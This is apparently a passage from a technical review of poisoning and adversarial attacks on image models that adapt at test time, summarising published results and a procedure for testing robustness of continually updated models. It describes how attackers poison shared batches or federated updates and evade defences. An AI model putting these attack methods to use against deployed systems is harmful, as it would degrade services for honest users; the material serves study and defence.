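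In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker with much less information. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters, its outputs or other users' images, but knows the adaptation method and trains a substitute model on similar data. Against Tent, the attacker sends images that make the substitute as uncertain as possible, which produces large and misleading updates.

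Against a method called DUA, random noise is enough. Ten noisy images lowered one DUA model's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%. DUA keeps running averages of the statistics:

μ_t = (1 − w_t) μ_{t−1} + w_t · (mean for the newest image)

In these experiments, the weight w_t was 0.1 × 0.94^t + 0.005. With these weights, the first ten images replace more than half of the mean saved from training. After about 100 images, each new one counts for only roughly 0.5%, so ten poisoned images arriving then would do far less damage.

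Harming a Tent model required many more poisoned images. After 40 batches of 200 poisoned images each, the accuracy of a Tent model trained on CIFAR-10 was 12.5 points lower on foggy images and 15.2 points lower on low-contrast ones. Adversarial training protected a test-time-training model against such attacks, but it reduced accuracy and made each training epoch about 13 times as long. Compressing or resizing the images didn't stop the attack.

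### Whether clean inputs repair the model

Cong and colleagues also tested whether later clean inputs undo the damage. For a DUA model on CIFAR-10 images with severe glass blur, the order of the inputs mattered more than the number of poisoned ones. "Clean" here means unpoisoned images with the same blur as the test images:

| Inputs received | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (no adaptation) | 58.1% |
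| 500 clean, then 500 poisoned | 44.4% |
| 500 poisoned, then 500 clean | 66.2% |
| 50 poisoned, then 500 clean | 66.6% |
| 20 poisoned, then 100 clean | 64.5% |

The running average explains the recovery. When each image counts for 0.5%, 500 clean images shrink an earlier distortion to about 8% of its size (0.995⁵⁰⁰), however many poisoned images caused it.

Clean inputs that arrive before the attack give little protection. With test-time training, 5,000 clean inputs raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6 points.

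The other three methods also recovered, but unlike DUA, they don't guarantee that the influence of old inputs will fade. Nothing in Tent's update pulls γ and β back to their original values. If poisoned inputs drove a Tent model to give every image the same class with full confidence, the entropy of its predictions would already be near zero, and clean images would produce almost no gradient to correct it. An operator can avoid relying on recovery by saving the original γ and β and restoring them, but this also discards useful adaptation, and the operator first has to notice the attack without labels.

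### An attacker with fewer advantages

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that the earlier work exaggerated the danger by assuming too powerful an attacker. They changed these assumptions:

| | Wu and colleagues | Cong and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows of the model | Current parameters | Nothing beyond the method | Original parameters, and the live model's answers to the attacker's own inputs |
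| Can the attacker read other users' inputs? | Yes | No | No |
| When the malicious inputs arrive | In the victim's batch | Mostly before the test | During use, between other users' batches |

The new attack works almost as well without access to the live model's parameters. It keeps a substitute model that starts as a copy of the original and learns to imitate the live model's answers to the attacker's inputs. In one version of the attack on CIFAR-10-C, the average error of three adaptation methods was 27.7% when the attacker used only the original model, 42.0% with the updated substitute and 45.5% with the live model itself.

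The effect of hiding other users' inputs is harder to isolate. When Su and colleagues adapted the distribution invading attack to their rules, they made two changes at once, replacing other users' images with the attacker's own and the live model with the original one. The adapted attack raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C only from 19.7% to 26.0%, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the attack's weakness came from each change.

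Timing seems to matter less, at least during use. Concentrating the poison in a short burst instead of spreading it out changed the average error under the two new attacks by less than a point on CIFAR-10-C. No experiment directly compared poisoning before and during use. In one test, though, Cong and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean batches, and Tent lost 2.9 to 11.6 points of accuracy when a fifth of the batches were poisoned.

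Putting the attacker's images in separate batches may be the most important change. Su and colleagues describe inserting poisoned batches between benign ones. The attacker then can't distort the μ and σ that the model uses for a victim's image, and can influence the prediction only through parameters that carry over from one batch to the next.

Their own attacks are designed for this. Both keep the internal features of the poisoned images close to those of ordinary ones, so that what the model learns from them also affects other users' images. The high-entropy version pushes predictions towards equal probabilities for all the wrong classes and zero for the right one, which causes large updates. The low-entropy version aims for confident wrong answers spread over many classes, because some methods skip uncertain inputs. The error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C images were:

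| Adaptation method | No attack | Adapted attack of Wu and colleagues | Adapted attack of Cong and colleagues | New, low entropy | New, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| EATA (skips uncertain inputs) | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| CoTTA (averages its weights over time) | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| ROID (blends in the original weights) | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

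Without adaptation, the error was 43.8%. CoTTA and ROID did much better than this frozen model under every attack, which supports the claim that adaptation is safer than earlier work suggested. The claim doesn't hold for Tent, which did worse than the frozen model under both new attacks. The "realistic" attacker is also still powerful, since it controls half of all inputs and can change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255.

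Adding defences to plain entropy minimisation one at a time shows which ones protect the better methods. Skipping uncertain inputs cut the error under the high-entropy attack from 73.9% to 35.9%, but cut it only from 54.1% to 46.2% under the low-entropy attack. Training the model to give consistent answers on randomly altered copies of each image lowered the two errors to 20.1% and 24.0%. Averaging the weights over time lowered them further, to 19.8% and 20.2%.

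### Newer attacks and the shared batch

An attacker may need even less access than Su and colleagues assume. The attack in *R.I.P* (2024) requires no model parameters, no training data and no access to other users' inputs. The attacker resubmits inputs that the model got wrong, and the model adapts to its own mistakes until its performance on at least one class collapses. The self-trained jailbreak detector had a similar weakness, since it learned from its own wrong labels.

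In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) aim for a less conspicuous effect, in which only images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch, get the attacker's label. This resembles a backdoor, but the attacker does not tamper with the training data. The attacker has the original model but does not know the adaptation method, the live parameters or other users' images. The attacker simulates many batches by repeatedly dividing their own images into stand-ins for victims, malicious inputs and bystanders, and optimises the perturbations over these batches.

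With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of triggered CIFAR-10-C images, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method, and on 88% to 97% of triggered ImageNet-C images. The overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal, so an operator who monitored nothing else would see little sign of the attack. But on two other measures of unusual behaviour, the attack was about as visible as a version that was not designed to avoid detection.

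The attack also got past several defences. Its images have lower entropy than benign ones, so filters for uncertain inputs don't remove them. It succeeded about 80% of the time against *MedBN*, since perturbations that shift a mean can also shift a median when the attacker controls enough of the batch or moves many features a little. CoTTA reduced the success rate to about 13%, but randomly blurring, cropping and flipping the malicious images raised it to 41%, without optimisation against CoTTA. CoTTA's strong results in the earlier table may therefore partly reflect attacks that weren't designed for it.

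The attack works only if the attacker's images share a batch with the victim's, which probably explains much of why the results for separate batches are more reassuring. An operator who can identify users could therefore avoid mixing their inputs in one batch. However, this could make batches smaller and their statistics noisier, and it wouldn't stop poisoning through γ and β.

### Adaptation shared between devices

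In federated adaptation, many devices adapt copies of a model to their own inputs, and a server averages the updates. Users then never share a batch with strangers, but they share the resulting parameters. Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, applied the high-entropy attack to ten such devices, five of them malicious. On the malicious devices, half of each batch was poisoned. Accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100-C images was:

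| Method | No attack | Honest devices | Malicious devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.3% | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| Tent, no sharing | 68.6% | 67.2% | 52.9% |
| Tent, averaged updates | 68.1% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| CoTTA, no sharing | 66.2% | 61.7% | 48.2% |
| CoTTA, averaged updates | 65.9% | 50.7% | 51.2% |

Averaging spread the damage to honest devices and removed nearly all the benefit of Tent. With CoTTA, honest devices would have done better without adaptation. The harm was milder on CIFAR-10-C, where Tent's accuracy on honest devices fell from 81.2% to 78.0%.

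Even without sharing, CoTTA's accuracy on honest devices was 4.5 points lower under attack than with no attack. Nothing from a malicious device reaches an honest one in that setting, so this part of the CoTTA result needs another explanation. The average under attack covers five devices instead of ten, which may account for some of the gap.

In the test with malicious devices, with no sharing between devices, CoTTA lost 18 points on clean images that were in the same batches as poisoned ones. Su and colleagues used the same kind of attack and network design on CIFAR-100-C but kept clean and poisoned images in separate batches, and CoTTA's error rose by only 0.4 points. The studies may differ in other settings too, but a gap this large fits the idea that averaging weights protects the parameters but not the batch statistics.

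Iftee and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped from 63.5% to 47.0% when they reduced the batch size from 200 to 10. They attribute this to large batches diluting the poison, but half of each malicious batch was poisoned whatever its size. Two likelier causes are that smaller batches give noisier statistics and that the model was updated more times, as the number of rounds rose from 75 to 1,500.

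### Attacks that change their own target

A tester can try thousands of perturbations on a frozen model without changing it. A model that adapts changes with every batch X_t:

f_{t+1} = A(f_t, X_t)

where A is the adaptation method. Su and colleagues point out that this undermines ordinary query attacks, which send many variants of an image and compare the answers, because each query changes the model that answers the next one. The attacker can search on a substitute model instead, and only the finished images then affect the target. A tester has the same problem, since even clean test images adapt the model. For three of their four methods, Cong and colleagues therefore restored the model to f_t after each measurement.

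Even after its parameters are restored, a model that recomputes μ and σ for each batch can resist an attack on an image in one batch but not in another, depending on the other images in the batch.

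## How to test the robustness of the deployed model

A robustness figure for a model that keeps learning means little unless the tester states which version they attacked and which version they used to compute the attack. Cairns and colleagues use the final state, f_T, for both, even when the developer computed the attacks used in training on an earlier version. They reason that an attacker faces the deployed model after it has adapted, rather than an intermediate checkpoint.

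### Why the attack should target the final state

The tester wants to know the worst case, which is the share of inputs x with label y for which

f_T(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x

An attack can try only some of the allowed x′, so the accuracy under that attack is an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy. Stale perturbations are also among the allowed x′, so they give an upper limit too, but it can be far above the worst-case accuracy. For example, the three-weight classifier at the start resisted every stale attack on inputs that a fresh attack could still flip.

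Cairns and colleagues state as a methodological principle, not a theorem, that perturbations from a fixed snapshot "need not remain aligned" with the final model, so resisting them doesn't imply resisting a white-box attack on f_T. They warn against this inference but don't predict how often it fails. Old attacks can still be strong, as Kim and Lee found with FGSM, but a tester can only find out how strong by running a fresh attack as well.

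A stream has no final state, so f_T is only the version that existed on the day of the test. In McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors, white-box attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4% under ordinary monthly updates, which a test right after hardening would have missed. A test result therefore applies only until the next update. If the attacker wants errors at any point in the stream, the weakest version released matters more than the latest.

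Many real attackers have only an older version or an incomplete copy of the deployed model. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) uses a similar argument to justify attacking CLIP without its defence, since attackers can download the public model but may not know what protects it. Such a test measures how well an attacker with that limited access would do, but it gives no assurance about one who obtains the current system. A perfect white-box test would cover both.

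White-box attacks can miss errors in practice, which is another reason to run attacks from earlier states of the model. In Kim and Lee's results for GDumb on CIFAR-100, PGD perturbations computed on the stage-9 model fooled the final model 98.0% of the time, while PGD run directly on the final model fooled it 94.4% of the time. The stage-9 figure leaves out the last ten classes, which may explain the gap, but direct PGD may also have missed some errors. The main result should be the white-box test of the current state, with the transfer tests reported beside it. The tester can get the tightest estimate by counting an input as safe only if the model resists every attack from every state.

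### A procedure

In practice, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Save the current version, the one before it, and any older version that an attacker could plausibly have.
2. Choose test inputs from classes that all these versions have learned, and check that the labels are still correct.
3. Compute a fresh attack on each version at several budgets, using an attack that fits how the model makes decisions.
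4. Run every attack on the current version and, if possible, on the others.
5. Check the white-box attack for signs of misleading gradients.
6. Repeat after every release. If the model updates with each example, test on a schedule and after events such as a new class or a drift alarm.

After an update, the tester can first try saved perturbations on the new version, which takes little compute. Any perturbation that fools the model exposes a real weakness, but if none does, the tester still has to compute new ones.

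### Building and checking the attack

Cairns and colleagues needed WB-Softmax because the output of Fuzzy ARTMAP gives an attacker almost no gradient to follow. They also tried the Square attack, which uses no gradients and sends up to 5,000 queries per image. On EMNIST-Letters, with a perturbation budget of 0.35, WB-Softmax fooled the undefended network on 96% of images and Square fooled it on 80%. Transfer attacks succeeded far less often. A query attack is therefore a useful additional check when the tester has no gradient attack designed for the model.

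They propose four checks, adapted from earlier work on misleading gradients:

1. One-step FGSM should succeed on a meaningful share of inputs.
2. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, because it can search the same region in more steps.
3. White-box attacks should do at least as well as transfer attacks.
4. Accuracy should fall smoothly as the budget grows.

The paper's published table of checks covers only undefended networks, at a perturbation budget of 0.35. It also replaces the FGSM check with a test that the smooth loss works better than the network's own hard choice of a winner. Defended networks need these checks more, since adversarial training can produce misleading gradients. Elsewhere in the paper, WB-Softmax did more damage than transfer attacks to every defended network, which fills part of the gap.

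Kim and Lee's Split-MNIST results narrowly fail the second check. Direct PGD fooled GDumb's final model on 12.7% of images, slightly fewer than the 13.1% for FGSM, and ER-ACE shows the same pattern. The step size may be the reason. Kim and Lee took 40 steps of ε/40, which reach the edge of the budget only if the gradient never changes sign along the way. Cairns and colleagues took 20 steps of ε/4, which add up to five times the budget. The step size can't explain all of the low success rates, because AutoAttack sets its step size automatically and still fooled GDumb on only 15.0% of images.

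A failed check is good evidence that the attack is weak or the test contains a mistake, but passing all four checks is much weaker evidence that the attack is strong. A poor PGD attack can still beat an even poorer FGSM attack.

### Varying the budget

A test at one budget can hide large differences between models, so Cairns and colleagues measure accuracy at seven budgets and summarise the results as the area under the robust accuracy curve (AURAC):

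AURAC = 1/(ε_max − ε_min) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with ε running from ε_min to ε_max

This is the average height of the curve. They estimate it by joining neighbouring points with straight lines, so the first and last budgets get half the weight of the others.

Different curves can have the same area. Suppose one model has accuracies of 80%, 40% and 0% at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while another has 50%, 40% and 30%. Both have an AURAC of 40%, but the first is better against an attacker limited to 0.1, and the second is better against one who can use 0.3. A tester should therefore publish the whole curve, and should compare areas only over the same range of budgets because the area also depends on that range.

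The curve can also reveal a faulty attack. A larger budget includes every perturbation allowed by a smaller one, so worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget. If measured accuracy does rise, the attack has missed stronger perturbations. At a budget of 0.5 on pixels between 0 and 1, the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, which leaves the model no information to tell them apart. If accuracy is still above that of a constant guess, the attack has failed to find even this simple solution.

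Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) report in *ReACT-CLIP* that their defence for CLIP keeps accuracy at about 60% for perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. It is suspicious that accuracy stays flat while the budget grows sixteenfold. They computed the attacks on CLIP without the defence, so the larger perturbations were optimised to fool a different system from the one they tested.

### Inputs that were wrong before the attack

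Cairns and colleagues attacked only images that the network already classified correctly, so their accuracies are conditional and must be multiplied by clean accuracy to cover all inputs. On EMNIST-Letters, the two-stage network had a conditional accuracy of 22.5% at a budget of 0.30. Its clean accuracy was 80.7%, so its robust accuracy over all images was 0.807 × 22.5%, or 18.2%. The same conversion lowers its AURAC from 39.8% to 32.1%.

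Conditional accuracy is especially risky for comparing versions of one model, because each update changes which inputs count. As with the malware detectors, a version that misclassifies the most fragile inputs even without an attack can look more robust than one that classifies them correctly, because those inputs are left out of its score. Accuracy under attack over all inputs avoids this by counting them as errors.

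### Attack state against model state

The results from several versions fit in one table. The figures here are invented. They give accuracy on the same 100 inputs, all from classes that f_1 had already learned, and count inputs that were wrong before the attack as failures:

| Attack computed on | Tested on f_1 | Tested on f_2 | Tested on f_3 (deployed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 86% | 80% |
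| f_1 | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| f_2 | 62% | 38% | 58% |
| f_3 | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Current robustness is 30%, the accuracy of f_3 under an attack crafted against f_3 itself. The rest of the f_3 column shows how much an attacker can lower that model's accuracy using an older copy. An attacker with f_2 can lower it from 80% to 58%, and one with f_1 only to 70%.

Accuracy under fresh attacks on each version of the model falls from 50% to 38% and then 30%. If a tester had computed attacks only once, on f_1, and reused them after each update, accuracy would have risen from 50% to 66% and then 70%, and the model would have seemed to be getting more robust.

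The table also separates two kinds of forgetting. Clean accuracy fell by 10 points and robust accuracy by 20. At first the model resisted attack on 50 of the 90 inputs it got right, or 56%. If it had kept that share, its robust accuracy would have been about 44% when its clean accuracy fell to 80%. Ordinary forgetting therefore accounts for about 6 of the 20 points, and weaker resistance on the inputs it still got right accounts for the other 14.

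Attacks computed on later versions matter if the operator restores an earlier version, for example after discovering poisoned data. Testers can also use the table to check the attacks themselves. In each column, the attack computed on the version under test should leave the lowest accuracy. If an attack computed on another version lowers accuracy further, the direct attack is too weak.

Average accuracy under attack can still hide changes on individual inputs. To find negative flips (inputs the model classified correctly under attack before an update but not after it), the tester has to run fresh attacks on both versions, keep the result for each input, and compare them.

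### Models that adapt during the test

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation whenever they receive an input. Some clean up the image, and others adjust the model. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported. Four of the results, for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, were:

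| What the defence does | Reported accuracy under attack | Re-measured | Same model without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Changes the image until altered copies give similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Increases confidence in the model's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Adds a layer designed to damp disturbances | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

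Four of the nine defences made an already robust model weaker. The defence in the second row also took 518 times as long as the plain model to predict.

Croce and colleagues recommend attacking the whole system, including its defence. If the defence's optimisation step has no usable gradient, the tester can run the step normally but compute the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. If the defence is random, the tester can average the gradient over several runs. An attack adapted to the defence should then do more damage than one that ignores it. If it doesn't, the adapted attack probably needs more work.

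They also found that reusing AutoAttack's output to test another model can overstate that model's robustness. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails or the model was already wrong, so some of the reused images are clean. For the defence in the last row, accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack's reused images but 52.2% on perturbations that raised the first model's loss, whether or not they fooled it. The same mistake could make an attack computed on an older version of a model look harmless.

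A model that learns from the test batch poses a further problem. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, write the attacker's task as

maximise over U′ the loss L(Γ(U′), U′)

where U′ is the attacked batch and Γ(U′) is the model after adapting to it. The batch determines both the questions and the model that answers them. Chen and colleagues first tried attacking the current model, letting it adapt, attacking the adapted model, and so on. This often failed because each new batch produced another model, and the perturbations were always one update out of date.

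The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) keeps all the models from earlier rounds and looks for perturbations that fool them together. The defence then adapts to these perturbations, and GMSA adds the new model to the collection and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the batch of perturbations that did the most damage. The idea is that perturbations that fool many nearby versions of the model will probably fool the next one too.

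One defence trains a new network for each batch, so that training and test images have similar internal features. On CIFAR-10, it kept 60.5% accuracy under PGD computed on a fixed model, 54.0% under the one-model-at-a-time attack, and 5.5% under GMSA. Another defence, RMC, adapts to each test image using similar training examples. It scored 93.1% on clean images and 97.6% under PGD. The PGD result can't be the true worst case, because an attacker could bring accuracy down to 93.1% by leaving the images unchanged. GMSA reduced RMC's accuracy to 8.0%.

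GMSA isn't always necessary. DENT, a defence related to Tent, starts each batch from the original model and adapts it by lowering the entropy of its predictions. With one robust base model, DENT had 80.1% accuracy against AutoAttack run directly on it. PGD perturbations that made the unadapted base model confidently wrong reduced this to 58.4%, and GMSA didn't lower it further. The base model alone scored 57.3%.

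In these tests, the inputs stayed in their natural order and the attacker couldn't see the defence's intermediate states. Chen and colleagues report that an attacker who can collect inputs and choose their order breaks DENT completely. A tester should therefore report the order of the inputs, how they were batched, and what the attacker could see. Each run should start from the same saved state, and the final run should use random numbers that the attacker hasn't seen.

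Fresh randomness can help a defence. When Chen and colleagues repeated adversarial training from scratch for each test batch, CIFAR-10 accuracy under their strongest attack was 54.1%, compared with 45.3% for an ordinary adversarially trained model. The attacker could only simulate the retraining and hope that the perturbations would transfer to the retrained model. A better simulation might lower the 54.1% accuracy, and few services could retrain a network for every batch.

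Some later work tests more strictly. One measure in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) is each image's worst result across nine attacks, including black-box and adaptive ones.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) shows how much can be missed by transfer tests, which remain common and use perturbations computed on a separate model. Its defence, SAFER, makes several randomly altered copies of each image and combines the model's predictions for them. The model then adapts to the combined prediction. On images of paintings, Tent with SAFER kept 73.1% accuracy under PGD perturbations from a separate model and 73.3% under AutoAttack perturbations from that same model. But when the attacker computed gradients through SAFER's random alterations, accuracy fell to between 13% and 18% with one random copy per step,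 and to about 6% or 7% with eight. AutoAttack is a stronger standard attack than PGD, but it did not reveal this weakness because its perturbations were also computed on the separate model.

### Guarantees for a sliding window

All these tests give upper limits on the model's robustness, which a better attack could lower. A certificate gives a proven lower limit that holds against every attacker within a stated budget. In *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023) derived a certificate for models that base each prediction on the last w items of a stream, such as a speech recogniser that processes the past few seconds of audio.

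The method adds random noise to each item before the model uses it. Let Z be the model's average performance over the stream with this noise, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Z_ε its average when an attacker also changes the items by at most ε on average. Then

|Z − Z_ε| ≤ w · ψ(ε)

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and changes measured by straight-line distance,

ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 σ))

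where erf is the Gauss error function.

The proof has three steps. First, noise blurs the difference between an original item and its altered version, so changing one item can alter a prediction's expected score by at most ψ of the size of the change. Second, each item appears in at most w windows, which gives the bound its factor of w. Third, ψ rises more slowly as the change grows, so the attacker can't exceed the bound by making large changes to a few items and none to the rest.

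If ε is a tenth of σ, ψ(ε) is about 0.04. With a window of two items, the attacker can lower average performance by at most 8 percentage points. With ten items the limit is 40 points, and with 26 it exceeds 100, so it guarantees nothing. More noise tightens the bound, but it can also make the model less accurate when nobody attacks.

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the stream, and it holds even if the attacker can alter an item again each time it appears in a new window. But it guarantees only average performance. An attacker could save the whole budget for when a car approaches a stop sign, and the certificate would still hold if the car misread the sign.

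The bound also assumes that the model's weights stay fixed. If the model learns from the stream, an early item can affect every later prediction through the weights, even after it has left the window. The effective window is then the whole stream, so the bound becomes useless as the stream grows. Kumar and colleagues cite reinforcement learning results suggesting that this dependence on length may be hard to avoid.

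The proof allows any fixed rule that turns the last w items into a prediction. In principle, the rule could train a new model from scratch on those items alone, if noise is added to them and the attacker can't change their labels. But with a training window of 1,000 items, the bound would be informative only if the average change were below about 0.0025σ.
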